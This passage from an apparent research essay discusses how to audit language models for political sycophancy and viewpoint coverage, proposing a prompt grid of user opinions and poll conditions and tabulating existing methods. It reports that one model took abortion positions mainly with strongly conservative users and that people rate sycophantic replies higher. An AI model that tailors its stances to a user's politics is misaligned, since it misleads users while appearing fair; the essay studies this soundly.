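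Such a test can also miss differences in who gets an answer. In Timoneda's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion far more often with strongly conservative users than with anyone else. It did so after several turns of conversation, whereas Anthropic's test uses single prompts. OpenAI's five versions reveal more about the user's politics, but they are different questions, so the answers may reasonably differ.

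A better audit would repeat the same question while varying the information it gives the model about the user and public opinion. It could use five user opinions, from strongly in favour to strongly against, and three poll conditions: most people agree, most people disagree, or no poll. That makes 15 versions of each question, or 2,250 prompts for 150 topics, which is fewer than the 2,700 in Anthropic's test. Repeating each prompt to allow for random variation would require more. For every type of user, researchers could report which positions the answers covered, which side they favoured and how often the model abstained.

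The results for each group would need to stay separate. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an option. If the groups are the same size, a model that reverses the two figures still predicts the correct overall share of 50%, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

The table shows how far existing tests go.

| Method or test | Measures agreement with the user | Measures range of views | Compares common and rare views |
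|---|---|---|---|
| Turning statements into questions | Yes | No | No |
| Considering the opposite hint | Yes | No | No |
| Self-blinding | Yes | No | No |
| Overton pluralistic reinforcement learning | No | Yes | No |
| MaxMin-RLHF | No | No | Only among groups of raters, mostly on style |
| OpenAI's evaluation | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's evaluation | No | Partly | No |

### Costs for users

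Covering every view by default would make some answers longer and less useful. A user asking which bus to take does not need several perspectives, and a user who has already decided on a contested issue may just want help writing to their representative. An assistant could instead name the other positions briefly and explain them on request.

Some personalization is worth keeping. An assistant can use a person's age or income to explain how a policy would affect them, without using their party affiliation to judge the policy. Self-blinding removes both kinds of information unless someone separates them first. Dubois and colleagues' experiments did not measure what users lose when a model stops responding to their stated beliefs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of that research, notes that some validation may be appropriate and leaves the effects on helpfulness,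 empathy and user satisfaction for future work.

Users may also dislike answers that include minority views. In earlier experiments, people tended to rate sycophantic replies higher than critical ones and to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased. An assistant that includes unwelcome positions could therefore seem less fair to users even though it informs them better. If developers keep training on those users' ratings, they may gradually undo the improvement. They could reduce this risk by also asking people with different opinions whether an answer represents their view, as OvertonBench does.
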